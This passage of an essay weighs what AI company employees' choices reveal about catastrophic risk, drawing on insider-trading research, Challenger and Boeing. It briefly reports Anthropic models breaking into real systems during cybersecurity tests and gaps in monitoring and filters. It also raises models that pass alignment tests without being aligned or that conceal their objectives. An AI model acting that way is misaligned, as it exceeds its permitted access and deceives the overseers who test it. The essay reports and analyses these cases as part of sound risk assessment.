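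Part of Karnofsky's confidence comes from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs won pledges quickly, while people fought over every line of a proposed law. He thought companies had kept about half of those pledges, perhaps more. But cage-free eggs cost the companies little, so the comparison supports his hopes for cheap safety measures and offers almost no evidence about expensive ones, such as holding back a profitable model. Carlsmith was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial costs.

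Worried employees also lose influence when they leave. They can no longer test unreleased models, object to a launch or persuade a colleague to train a system more safely.

### Why no company slows down alone

Companies face a version of the same problem. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said developers who fear extinction keep building because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 acknowledged that no company could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure".

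In a made-up example, two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. A's leaders assign points to the business they win and subtract 2 or 4 points for each percentage point of catastrophic risk, depending on how much they dread a catastrophe.

| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's business gain | A's score at 2 points per percentage point | A's score at 4 points per percentage point |
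|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 5% | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Race | Slow | 18% | 90 | 54 | 18 |
| Slow | Race | 18% | 10 | −26 | −62 |
| Race | Race | 20% | 50 | 10 | −30 |

At 2 points, A does better by racing whether B slows down (54 against 40) or races (10 against −26). If B's leaders have the same values, both companies race and each scores 10, although each would have scored 40 if both had slowed down.

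If A's leaders subtract 4 points for each percentage point of risk, A scores 30 by slowing down when B does and 18 by racing. But if B races, A still races, because it scores −30 by racing and −62 by slowing down. Slowing down alone would cut the risk only from 20% to 18%, and A would lose 40 points of business. A's leaders would do it only if they subtracted more than 20 points per percentage point, ten times the lower figure. As their fear grows, they become willing to sign an agreement to slow down long before they become willing to slow down alone. In between, until there is an agreement, they behave just like leaders who are much less afraid.

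Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a picture of AI because he thinks too many developers want to race. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. In the table, this would be like B's leaders subtracting nothing for catastrophe. B would then gain 40 points by racing no matter what A does, and A couldn't change B's mind by slowing down or promising to. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit.

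He has considered a more extreme case, in which everyone who shares his views stays away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but he thinks the world would be worse off overall. He therefore concedes that worried people who build AI speed it up a little, and his argument depends on their good influence being worth more than the lost time.

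Some of the evidence has changed since Karnofsky spoke. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The following month, according to Axios, Sam Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow down. If these leaders mean what they say, more of the race fits the table than Karnofsky thought. But they and American officials also fear falling behind China, and an agreement does little if a capable competitor stays out of it.

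### Is the argument too convenient?

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he had rationalized taking a job he should have refused. One commented that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of contorted reasoning. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and the answers differently.

The suspicion is reasonable, because nobody can measure a change of 0.001 percentage points in the risk of extinction, or even be sure of its direction, and people tend to resolve such doubts in favor of a job they want. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he has a large financial interest in its success wherever he works. Carlsmith said he would try to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value, but acknowledged some risk of bias remained. Employees at rival companies also can't all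 be right that theirs is the most careful.

But self-interest probably distorts insiders' views of whether their work helps more than it distorts their estimates of the danger. The simplest excuse for working on a dangerous technology is that it isn't dangerous. An employee who says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe has given up that excuse and needs a more complicated one. Outsiders should be more skeptical when insiders say that their work helps than when they say that the risk is high. This is less true at a company like Anthropic, where many employees are worried about the risk and sounding worried may help someone fit in.

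A broader objection is that "someone else would do it" excuses almost any job that others would take. A man who sells cigarettes to children could use this defense, and some weapons scientists did use it. But if his replacement would sell just as many, the argument shows only that quitting would achieve nothing, which doesn't do much to justify selling them. Safety researchers make a stronger claim, that their replacements would do the work less well or that nobody would do it. Engineers who make models more capable have a harder case to make, because their work probably brings dangerous systems slightly closer. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is the prospect that someone else will build it. He also warns that people can misuse this justification when they really mean "I want to be part of the action".

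The objection becomes more serious when many people reason this way. Suppose each of 5,000 employees raises the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that leaving would make almost no difference, yet together they raise the risk by 5 percentage points, for example from 15% to 20%. Nor can they all claim to be replaceable, because a company that could easily replace one engineer would struggle to replace 2,000 who left in the same month.

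A company of responsible people can therefore still act irresponsibly. Financial incentives make this more likely, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for them financially. A company that considered only money would choose a 5% chance of destroying the world over a 6% chance of going bankrupt. Every employee might prefer to risk bankruptcy and still fail to change the company's decision. Some see only their own part of the project, others assume they would be replaced if they objected, and those who object most strongly have often already left. This defends the employees' sincerity, but it is also a reason not to judge a company by their good intentions.

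Critics also point out that anyone who builds AI only because others will can say so publicly and ask governments to stop everyone, including their own employer. Carlsmith came close to this when he wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that he supported efforts to bring about such a restriction. He had agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need its approval only to write about his own work there. Most employees of frontier AI companies have not publicly called for a halt, and critics take their silence as a sign that they don't want one.

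Some safety researchers answer that they doubt governments would pass a ban or enforce it well, so they prefer to push for smaller measures. Others fear that if they publicly called for a ban, senior managers would see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The first answer is an ordinary disagreement about policy. The second weakens the case for staying, because an employee who would lose all influence by stating an opinion that many colleagues share probably had little to begin with.

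### Choices that still reveal beliefs

Even if staying reveals little, an employee's choice of work within the company can reveal more. Someone who moves from making models more capable to making them safer usually keeps about the same shares, so money explains less of that decision than of a decision to resign. Suppose 10% of frightened engineers and 2% of calm ones ask for such a move in a given year. The likelihood ratio is 5, so an outsider who had put the chance that a particular engineer was frightened at 20% should raise it to about 56% after seeing the request. Companies rarely announce these moves, though, and skills and fashion also influence them.

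Employees' requests inside the company are evidence of their beliefs for a similar reason. A researcher who argues for delaying a launch, or for giving safety work computing power that a profitable product could use, risks annoying colleagues and reducing the value of everyone's shares, including their own. Carlsmith expected to differ from most of Anthropic's staff in how much he worried about AI systems escaping human control, and thought he might push harder for regulation. If he did, his requests would be better evidence of his beliefs than his employment there. Outsiders usually learn of such requests only when someone leaks them or a court orders the company to disclose them.

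Support for a binding halt on all developers is a more direct test, because rivals would have to stop too. It also depends on how high an employee thinks the risk is, whereas two employees with very different estimates could have the same reasons to stay in their jobs. Suppose a halt would cut the risk by three-quarters, but the delay to new medicines and other benefits would be as bad as a 3-percentage-point increase in the risk. An employee who puts the risk at 20% should support the halt, because it would lower the risk by 15 points. One who puts it at 2% should oppose it, because it would lower the risk by only 1.5 points.

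Carlsmith thinks even a purely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later, after more safety research. Some of the optimists Sun met might refuse to wait that long for a cure, even if they agreed with Carlsmith about the danger, so opposing a halt doesn't prove that someone thinks the risk is low. Supporting a halt also requires little sacrifice while none is in prospect. Support is stronger evidence of concern once legislators are considering a specific bill, especially if it comes from an employee who campaigns for the bill while holding shares that would lose most of their value if it passed.

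## Do insiders know more? Evidence from trades and departures in other companies

Even if we can infer what an insider believes, that belief deserves extra weight only if insiders know something relevant that other people don't. Employees of frontier AI companies know a great deal that the public doesn't, but it is less clear how much of it bears on a catastrophe. Research on other companies helps, because economists have spent decades comparing the actions of executives, directors and ordinary staff with what happened next.

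### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders often can't use a frontier AI company's best model. In July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one that its *Risk Report* (2026) calls only "Model 2". Insiders also see test results and records of misbehavior that the company never publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions three kinds of unpublished evidence behind an Anthropic report from February 2026: the company's own tests of how well its models do AI research, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff use the models.

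METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has seen more inside information than most outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private data on capabilities and monitoring. It then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, studied data on training and staffing, and took no payment.

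METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

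The private evidence was more worrying than the public version on two matters. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

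*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

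Both discrepancies involve the same company, so they don't show that withheld evidence is usually worse than published evidence. In the pilot with four companies, METR reported that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But a company chooses what to publish, and it will probably favor the less alarming version.

### What insiders can't see

A company can also hold evidence that none of its employees has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed some records, and in August staff collecting material for METR found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. For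 about seven months, employees had judged the safety of Anthropic's models without knowing about the January break-in.

Something similar happened with the filters meant to stop people from using the models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter that it had previously missed.

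Employees' impressions of their own work can also mislead them. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about 2 times faster. The figures measure different things, since an engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for computing power, and all ten may fail. But someone who feels 12 times faster could easily overestimate how quickly the technology is advancing. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because such surveys are hard to calibrate.

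### Which questions access helps with

Inside access is most useful when the answer already exists somewhere in the company. An employee can find out whether a model passed a test, how long an alarm went unanswered, or whether a safety team received the computing power it was promised. Access also helps employees forecast the next few months, because they see models in training before anyone else.

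Inside knowledge helps much less in judging whether a future system, far more capable than today's, would escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, complains of a "massive information asymmetry" between companies and outside scientists. But she also points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to seize control. A model can do well on an alignment test because it is well aligned or because its training taught it to pass such tests, and insiders often can't tell which. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become much more capable.

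In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger described current models as mostly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. His experience with existing models was therefore somewhat reassuring, and his fear came from arguments about what would happen later. Outsiders can judge those arguments without seeing anything secret. The incidents of summer 2026 have since made his assessment of current models look generous, and insiders do have an advantage with that kind of evidence.

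*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that near-term evidence may do little to settle the larger question. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups' views moved little closer during the study.

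An insider who learned every secret at their company could still disagree with a well-informed skeptic about the probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred, like Anna and Ben in the earlier example. They would disagree mostly about how to extrapolate, and insiders may or may not be good at that.

### What executives' trades predict

Finance is the best place to test what insiders know, because their trades can be compared with later share prices. US securities law requires a listed company's officers, directors and largest shareholders to report their trades in its stock. It also forbids them to trade on important information that the public lacks, but many legal trades still reflect a better understanding of the business than outside investors have.

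People sell shares for many reasons unrelated to what they know about the company. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) uses a simple rule to remove many of these uninformative trades. It covers trades reported from 1986 to 2007 by people who had traded in each of the previous three years. Those who had traded in the same calendar month in all three years, such as a director who sells every April to pay a tax bill, count as routine traders. The rest count as opportunistic.

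More than half of the trades were routine and predicted nothing. The rest, which were opportunistic, predicted both returns and later news about the companies. An investor who bought the shares that opportunistic traders were buying, and bet against those they were selling, would have earned about 0.82% a month, or roughly 10% a year, more than the strategy's risks explained. The best-informed traders tended to live near the company, to work for badly governed firms, and not to be top executives.

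A difference of 10% a year is large for an investor with hundreds of stocks, but an outsider can't draw a firm conclusion from a single trade, such as one executive's sale. If individual shares typically end a year about 40 percentage points above or below their average return, a share that opportunistic insiders had bought would beat one they had sold in about 57 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

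Sales are also less informative than purchases. Lakonishok and Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, examined companies on the main American exchanges from 1975 to 1995. Purchases predicted higher returns, mostly at smaller companies, while sales had no predictive power. This makes sense because executives may sell to raise cash or diversify, whatever they expect of the company, and they rarely have similar reasons to buy. Cohen and colleagues' method shows that some sales are informative once habitual ones are excluded. Nobody can yet identify the habitual sales at a newly listed company such as Anthropic, because its insiders have no three-year record of trades.

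Studies like these probably overstate their effects somewhat, because researchers are more likely to publish patterns that work. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the returns were 26% lower outside the periods the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication, when investors could trade on them. Even if reduced by 26%, the return on opportunistic trades would have been more than 7% a year.

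### What ordinary employees know

Most people at frontier AI companies are not executives, so evidence about rank-and-file staff applies to them better than evidence about executives. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied more than 50,000 employees of seven companies who held stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Holding an option lets an employee profit from later price rises without risking any money, so using it early hints at low expectations. Share returns were worse in the six months after employees used many options than in the six months after they used few. Junior employees' decisions were informative too, so people below the top of these companies also had useful knowledge.

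Babenko and Sen (2016) asked in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* whether employees also reveal good news. Many American companies let staff buy shares through payroll deductions, often at a discount of up to 15%. A worker who pays $85 for a share worth $100 and sells it immediately makes nearly 18%, so most people who can spare the money should take part whatever they think of the company. Even so, companies in the top quarter for employee purchases outperformed those in the bottom quarter by about 10% over the next year.

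Employees' retirement choices, by contrast, show no sign of inside knowledge. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, looked at how employees of large American companies divided the retirement contributions they controlled. Employees put about 10% of those contributions into company stock where the shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where they had done best. These choices did not predict future returns. Employees had assumed that good past returns would continue, and some of them lost heavily. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its own shares made up around 60% of the money in its employees' retirement plan.

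These results are compatible if the kind of decision matters. Someone in a share purchase plan chooses a contribution every few months and can sell soon afterward, so a change in the business is likely to affect the choice. Many people set their retirement contributions once and leave them for years. The employees Benartzi studied may have known just as much about next quarter's sales, but they didn't use that knowledge when they set their contributions.

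This is a reason not to infer much from AI employees' long-held shares. Those shares resemble the ones in retirement accounts more than the ones bought through purchase plans, because the companies' valuations have risen sharply and holding on often requires no decision. An employee who has watched a grant multiply in value several times may simply expect the growth to continue.

### What departures predict

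Researchers have also studied resignations. In *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns*, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2021) used the CVs of people who had worked at listed companies to measure how many ordinary employees each company was gaining or losing. These flows predicted the company's later share returns. Accounting data and surveys suggested that workers had sensed how earnings would change, and that investors were slow to notice.

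The study measured the movement of whole workforces, which averages out individual reasons for leaving, such as a new baby or a bad boss. A handful of resignations over safety is a much noisier sample. By the broader measure, the signal from frontier AI companies has been favorable, since they have been hiring quickly and attracting researchers from one another. But the flows predicted company performance, so a rush of recruits to Anthropic would have been good evidence about its revenue but no evidence about whether its models were safe.

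Directors are a closer match for safety researchers, because part of their job is to spot problems. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, studied outside directors who left American boards unexpectedly. The companies they left then had worse share returns and profits. These companies were also more likely to correct their accounts, face lawsuits from shareholders, make bad acquisitions or suffer an extreme fall in share price.

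Directors may leave because they see trouble coming, or losing a good director may itself cause the trouble. To separate these explanations, the three economists looked at directors who had died, since a death also removes a director but isn't a decision to avoid trouble. If losing the director were the cause, companies should have done as badly after deaths as after unexpected resignations. The evidence better fitted the explanation that directors had seen trouble coming.

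This supports a limited form of the first reading of insiders' behavior. People with oversight duties tend to leave before bad news, even when they don't say why. Outsiders who took the 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety teams as a sign of problems inside the company were making an inference that has worked elsewhere, and later reporting on the teams' computing power supported it. However, the directors foresaw only trouble at a single company within a few years.

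### The crash that insiders missed

Before the housing crash of 2007 and 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them around the world. When American house prices fell, the losses nearly brought down the financial system. Many people assumed afterward that the bankers who made these securities had known they were dangerous and carried on for the bonuses.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what the bankers had done with their own homes. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendee list of a 2006 securitization industry conference and traced their property transactions in public records. They compared these managers with 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside the housing business and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate.

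The managers had good reason to use what they knew when buying and selling their own homes. A bonus might have induced them to sell bad securities to strangers, but it gave them no reason to overpay for a house. If they had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes before it or at least avoided buying more, but on average they did neither. From 2004 to 2006 they were more likely than the comparison groups to buy second homes or move into more expensive homes, and their property investments did worse.

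Although the managers worked with home loans every day, as a group they did not see the problem in the housing market as a whole. Some of their behavior has other explanations. High bonuses during the boom gave them money for bigger houses. Even a worried banker might keep the family home to avoid moving the children to a new school, which helps explain why so few managers sold. But neither point explains why people who feared a crash would add a second house.

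*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examined the chief executives of nearly 100 large American banks. They had not cut their holdings in their banks before or during the crisis, and they lost about $30 million each on average. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did no better than the others, and by some measures did worse. The executives' holdings in 2006 probably did reflect confidence in their banks, but an observer could not have used them to predict the crisis.

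Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) disputed the idea that such losses show executives had been betting their own fortunes. In *The Wages of Failure*, they counted what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008, had taken out in cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. The totals were about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, much more than the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of that period. The executives lost a great deal when the banks collapsed but still made far more than they lost.

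This is a strong reply to the claim that executives had no incentive to take risks, because the shares they lost were what remained after years of cashing out. It is weaker evidence that they foresaw the crisis. They had been selling shares and collecting bonuses since 2000, long before anyone could have foreseen the events of 2008, so the sales look more like ordinary diversification than an attempt to get out before the crash. Few of them sold everything in 2006 or 2007, though doing so would have made them much richer.

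Some bank executives apparently knew before the financial crisis that their banks were at risk. Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipation of the Financial Crisis*, examined share sales before house prices peaked in the middle of 2006. Higher sales by a bank's five highest executives predicted worse share returns during the crisis, while sales by independent directors and other officers didn't. Among banks heavily exposed to real estate, top executives' sales that were one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, were associated with returns about 13 percentage points lower.

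That finding fits with the average chief executive's failure to sell. Executives at the riskiest banks sold more because they could tell that their own bank was taking bigger risks than its rivals. They could know that without knowing when a crisis would come.

### Near questions and distant ones

The studies agree fairly well that insiders are good at judging their own company's prospects over the next few months or years, but poor at foreseeing rare events that affect everyone. Lakonishok and Lee did find that insiders' combined trades predicted movements of the whole market a little better than a simple rule of buying after prices fall. But ordinary market swings, unlike financial crises, happen often enough for people to learn from them.

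Feedback is probably the main reason. A sales manager who forecasts revenue every quarter can check 20 forecasts against results in five years. AI researchers get much less feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a colleague puts it at 0.1%. If the yearly risk is constant, the first estimate implies a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, and the second implies almost 100%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 for the researcher's estimate relative to the colleague's. Neither has learned much about who is the better judge, and evidence that the researcher was right may come too late to help anyone.

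Applied to AI, this gives different answers for different questions.

| Question | When insiders find out | Chances to learn from earlier mistakes | Insiders' likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the next model do a particular task? | Weeks or months | With every new model | Large |
| Does monitoring catch misbehaving models? | Months, sometimes longer | After tests and incidents | Large |
| Will the company keep its safety promises? | Months or years | Several so far | Large |
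| How much will AI speed up AI research in the next few years? | Years | A few so far | Moderate |
| Would a superintelligent system kill everyone? | Perhaps never in time to act | None | Small |

The comparison with housing may understate what insiders at AI companies know. The nationwide fall in house prices resulted from the decisions of millions of borrowers and thousands of lenders, and no bank could see more than a small part of it. An AI catastrophe could begin with one model at one company. If it did, the people who knew that the model had concealed its objectives, or that its monitoring kept failing, would know about the cause itself. They would most resemble the executives who knew that their own bank was dangerously exposed, and whose sales did predict how it fared.

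How much more insiders know about the risk of a catastrophe depends on how soon it would come and how much warning there would be. Insiders should know a good deal more than outsiders about a disaster in the next year or two caused by a model already in training. But a researcher at Anthropic may have little advantage over a well-read professor in predicting a disaster in the 2040s caused by a kind of system that nobody has designed yet. Hubinger's ten-year forecast covers both possibilities, and nobody else can tell how much of his 10% comes from each.

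The failures in finance also weaken some of the four readings more than others. Securitization managers and bank chiefs were too calm. Their example counts heavily against the argument from shareholdings, because many knowledgeable people risked their own money on expectations that proved wrong. It counts less against warnings, since the managers missed a real danger rather than raising a false alarm. But that is partly because economists pick crises that happened and ask who foresaw them. They rarely study insiders who predicted a crash that never came, so this research can't show how often frightened insiders are wrong.

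The distinction between routine and opportunistic trades may apply to AI better than any of the specific results. A trade was informative when it broke with the person's own habits, and the same is likely to be true of warnings. Dario Amodei's published estimate of the risk has barely changed since 2023, so hearing it again adds almost no information. We would learn more if he doubled it, or if researchers who had dismissed the danger for years began asking for transfers to safety work in the same month that a new model finished training.

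## What engineers, doctors and weapons scientists did about dangers they understood

Executives knew a lot about their own companies but little about a general crash. But an AI catastrophe would be physical rather than financial, and there are also records of what people who worked close to other physical dangers did beforehand.

### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that Florida would be close to freezing overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster against burning gas, and cold made the rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

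*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs the conference call that followed. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings any colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on an earlier flight. On that flight, gas had leaked past a seal and left jet-black grease. But soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. George Hardy, a NASA official, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

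Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favor of launching. A senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The next day a booster seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

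Lund later testified that the burden of proof had switched during the call. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers tried to prove the boosters would fail. Nobody could have proved that, since most of the seals on Challenger held.

Outsiders could have inferred almost none of this from anyone's behavior. Thiokol had certified the boosters on January 9 without mentioning the O-rings. Even the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Boisjoly felt "badly defeated" but took it no further, because he believed managers were entitled to overrule engineers after hearing them out. An outsider watching Thiokol for resignations would have seen nothing unusual. The astronauts' willingness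 to board was also uninformative, since they almost certainly knew less about the seals than the officials did.

### Whom to ask

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

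Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% if the engineers were right and 0.025% if the managers were, so a loss by then was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 missions had ended in a loss, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. The engineers disagreed with one another on this, so the shuttle case doesn't show that outsiders should always trust the engineers.

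| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA center in charge of them | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers probably knew the shuttle's main engines best, but they were also judging their own product. Their estimate of the risk of engine failure was about 33 times lower than that of the NASA engineers who supervised them. Feynman thought that undiscovered faults alone made the risk at least 1 in 500. The highest estimate wasn't necessarily the most accurate, however. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, although NASA did improve the engines after 1986.

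Feynman suggested that the managers may have professed such confidence to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or may have sincerely believed their number because they talked so little with their own engineers. He also described how people can grow used to a fault they see repeatedly. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When hot gas burned one a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, officials claimed a "safety factor of three." They also cited the successful flight as evidence that the next one would be safe, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

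He most trusted the people who checked the shuttle's software. An independent group tested each program as if it were a hostile customer, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle program.

The best people to ask are therefore those who understand the technology, are employed to find its faults and don't have to defend it. At an AI company, evaluators and security testers fit that description better than executives or the engineers who trained the model.

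Concern at NASA fell with seniority, whereas Samuel Marks says that it rises with seniority at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is no lower than what his researchers say in public. So outsiders have less reason to suspect that alarmed engineers at Anthropic are working for complacent managers. But the shuttle engineers' estimates had better support, because they could draw on a record of earlier rocket flights and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of those flights, so anyone who proposed a risk of 1 in 100,000 had to explain why the shuttle would do thousands of times better than the average rocket.

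### Boeing's simulators

In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of internal messages about the 737 MAX, an airliner that had crashed twice, killing 346 people (ASIS International, *Internal Boeing Messages Mocked 737 MAX Regulators*). In a February 2018 exchange, before the first crash, an employee asked another pilot, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft?" The employee said he wouldn't, and his colleague agreed.

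Boeing's staff were discussing the simulators on which airline pilots would train, though the remark reads like a confession that they thought the plane was unsafe to fly. BusinessLIVE's *E-mails reveal Boeing employees knew about 737 Max problems* (2020) reports that a small number of people wrote the messages, mainly technical pilots and staff who were getting the simulators approved. Another employee, quoted by HeraldNet, blamed the simulator program's troubles on schedule pressure and Boeing's choice of the cheapest supplier.

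Investigators linked both crashes to something else, a flight control system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. An earlier batch of messages bears more directly on the crashes, because in one of them the MAX's chief technical pilot told a colleague about trouble with MCAS, according to Good Morning America. The Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the messages released in January and said they pointed to no safety risks it hadn't already identified (Fortune, 2020).

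Still, the two pilots were worried about something real. BloombergQuint's *Internal Boeing Messages Say 737 Max ‘Designed by Clowns’* explains that Boeing had sold the MAX partly by promising that pilots of older 737s would need only a short computer course. Days before the messages came out, the company dropped its opposition to compulsory simulator training. An outsider who had seen the exchange in 2018 and refused to fly on a MAX would have made a good decision, but partly for the wrong reason.

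Publication also makes such remarks look rarer than they are. Employees of large companies constantly complain and exaggerate to one another, and a search through years of messages at a sound manufacturer would probably turn up something just as quotable. If, for example, investigators would find a message like this in 80% of badly run aircraft programs and 40% of good ones, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.

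If Boeing's pilots had actually kept their families off the plane, that would have been far better evidence. Passengers can usually switch to a different aircraft easily and avoid the danger completely. None of the published messages shows whether the pilots' families did so. For smoking, researchers have records of the experts' own habits.

### Doctors who quit smoking

In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent a questionnaire about smoking to the doctors on Britain's medical register, and 34,440 men gave usable replies. In 1954 they reported that the smokers were dying of lung cancer at a higher rate than the non-smokers. The researchers kept asking about the doctors' smoking habits, and *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) compared the doctors' cigarette consumption with that of British men of the same age.

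| Doctors' age in 1951 | 1951 | 1956 | 1966 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 69% | 61% | 40% | 28% |
| 40–44 | 90% | 66% | 55% | 43% |
| 60–64 | 109% | 107% | 67% | 55% |
| All ages | 88% | 68% | 51% | 37% |

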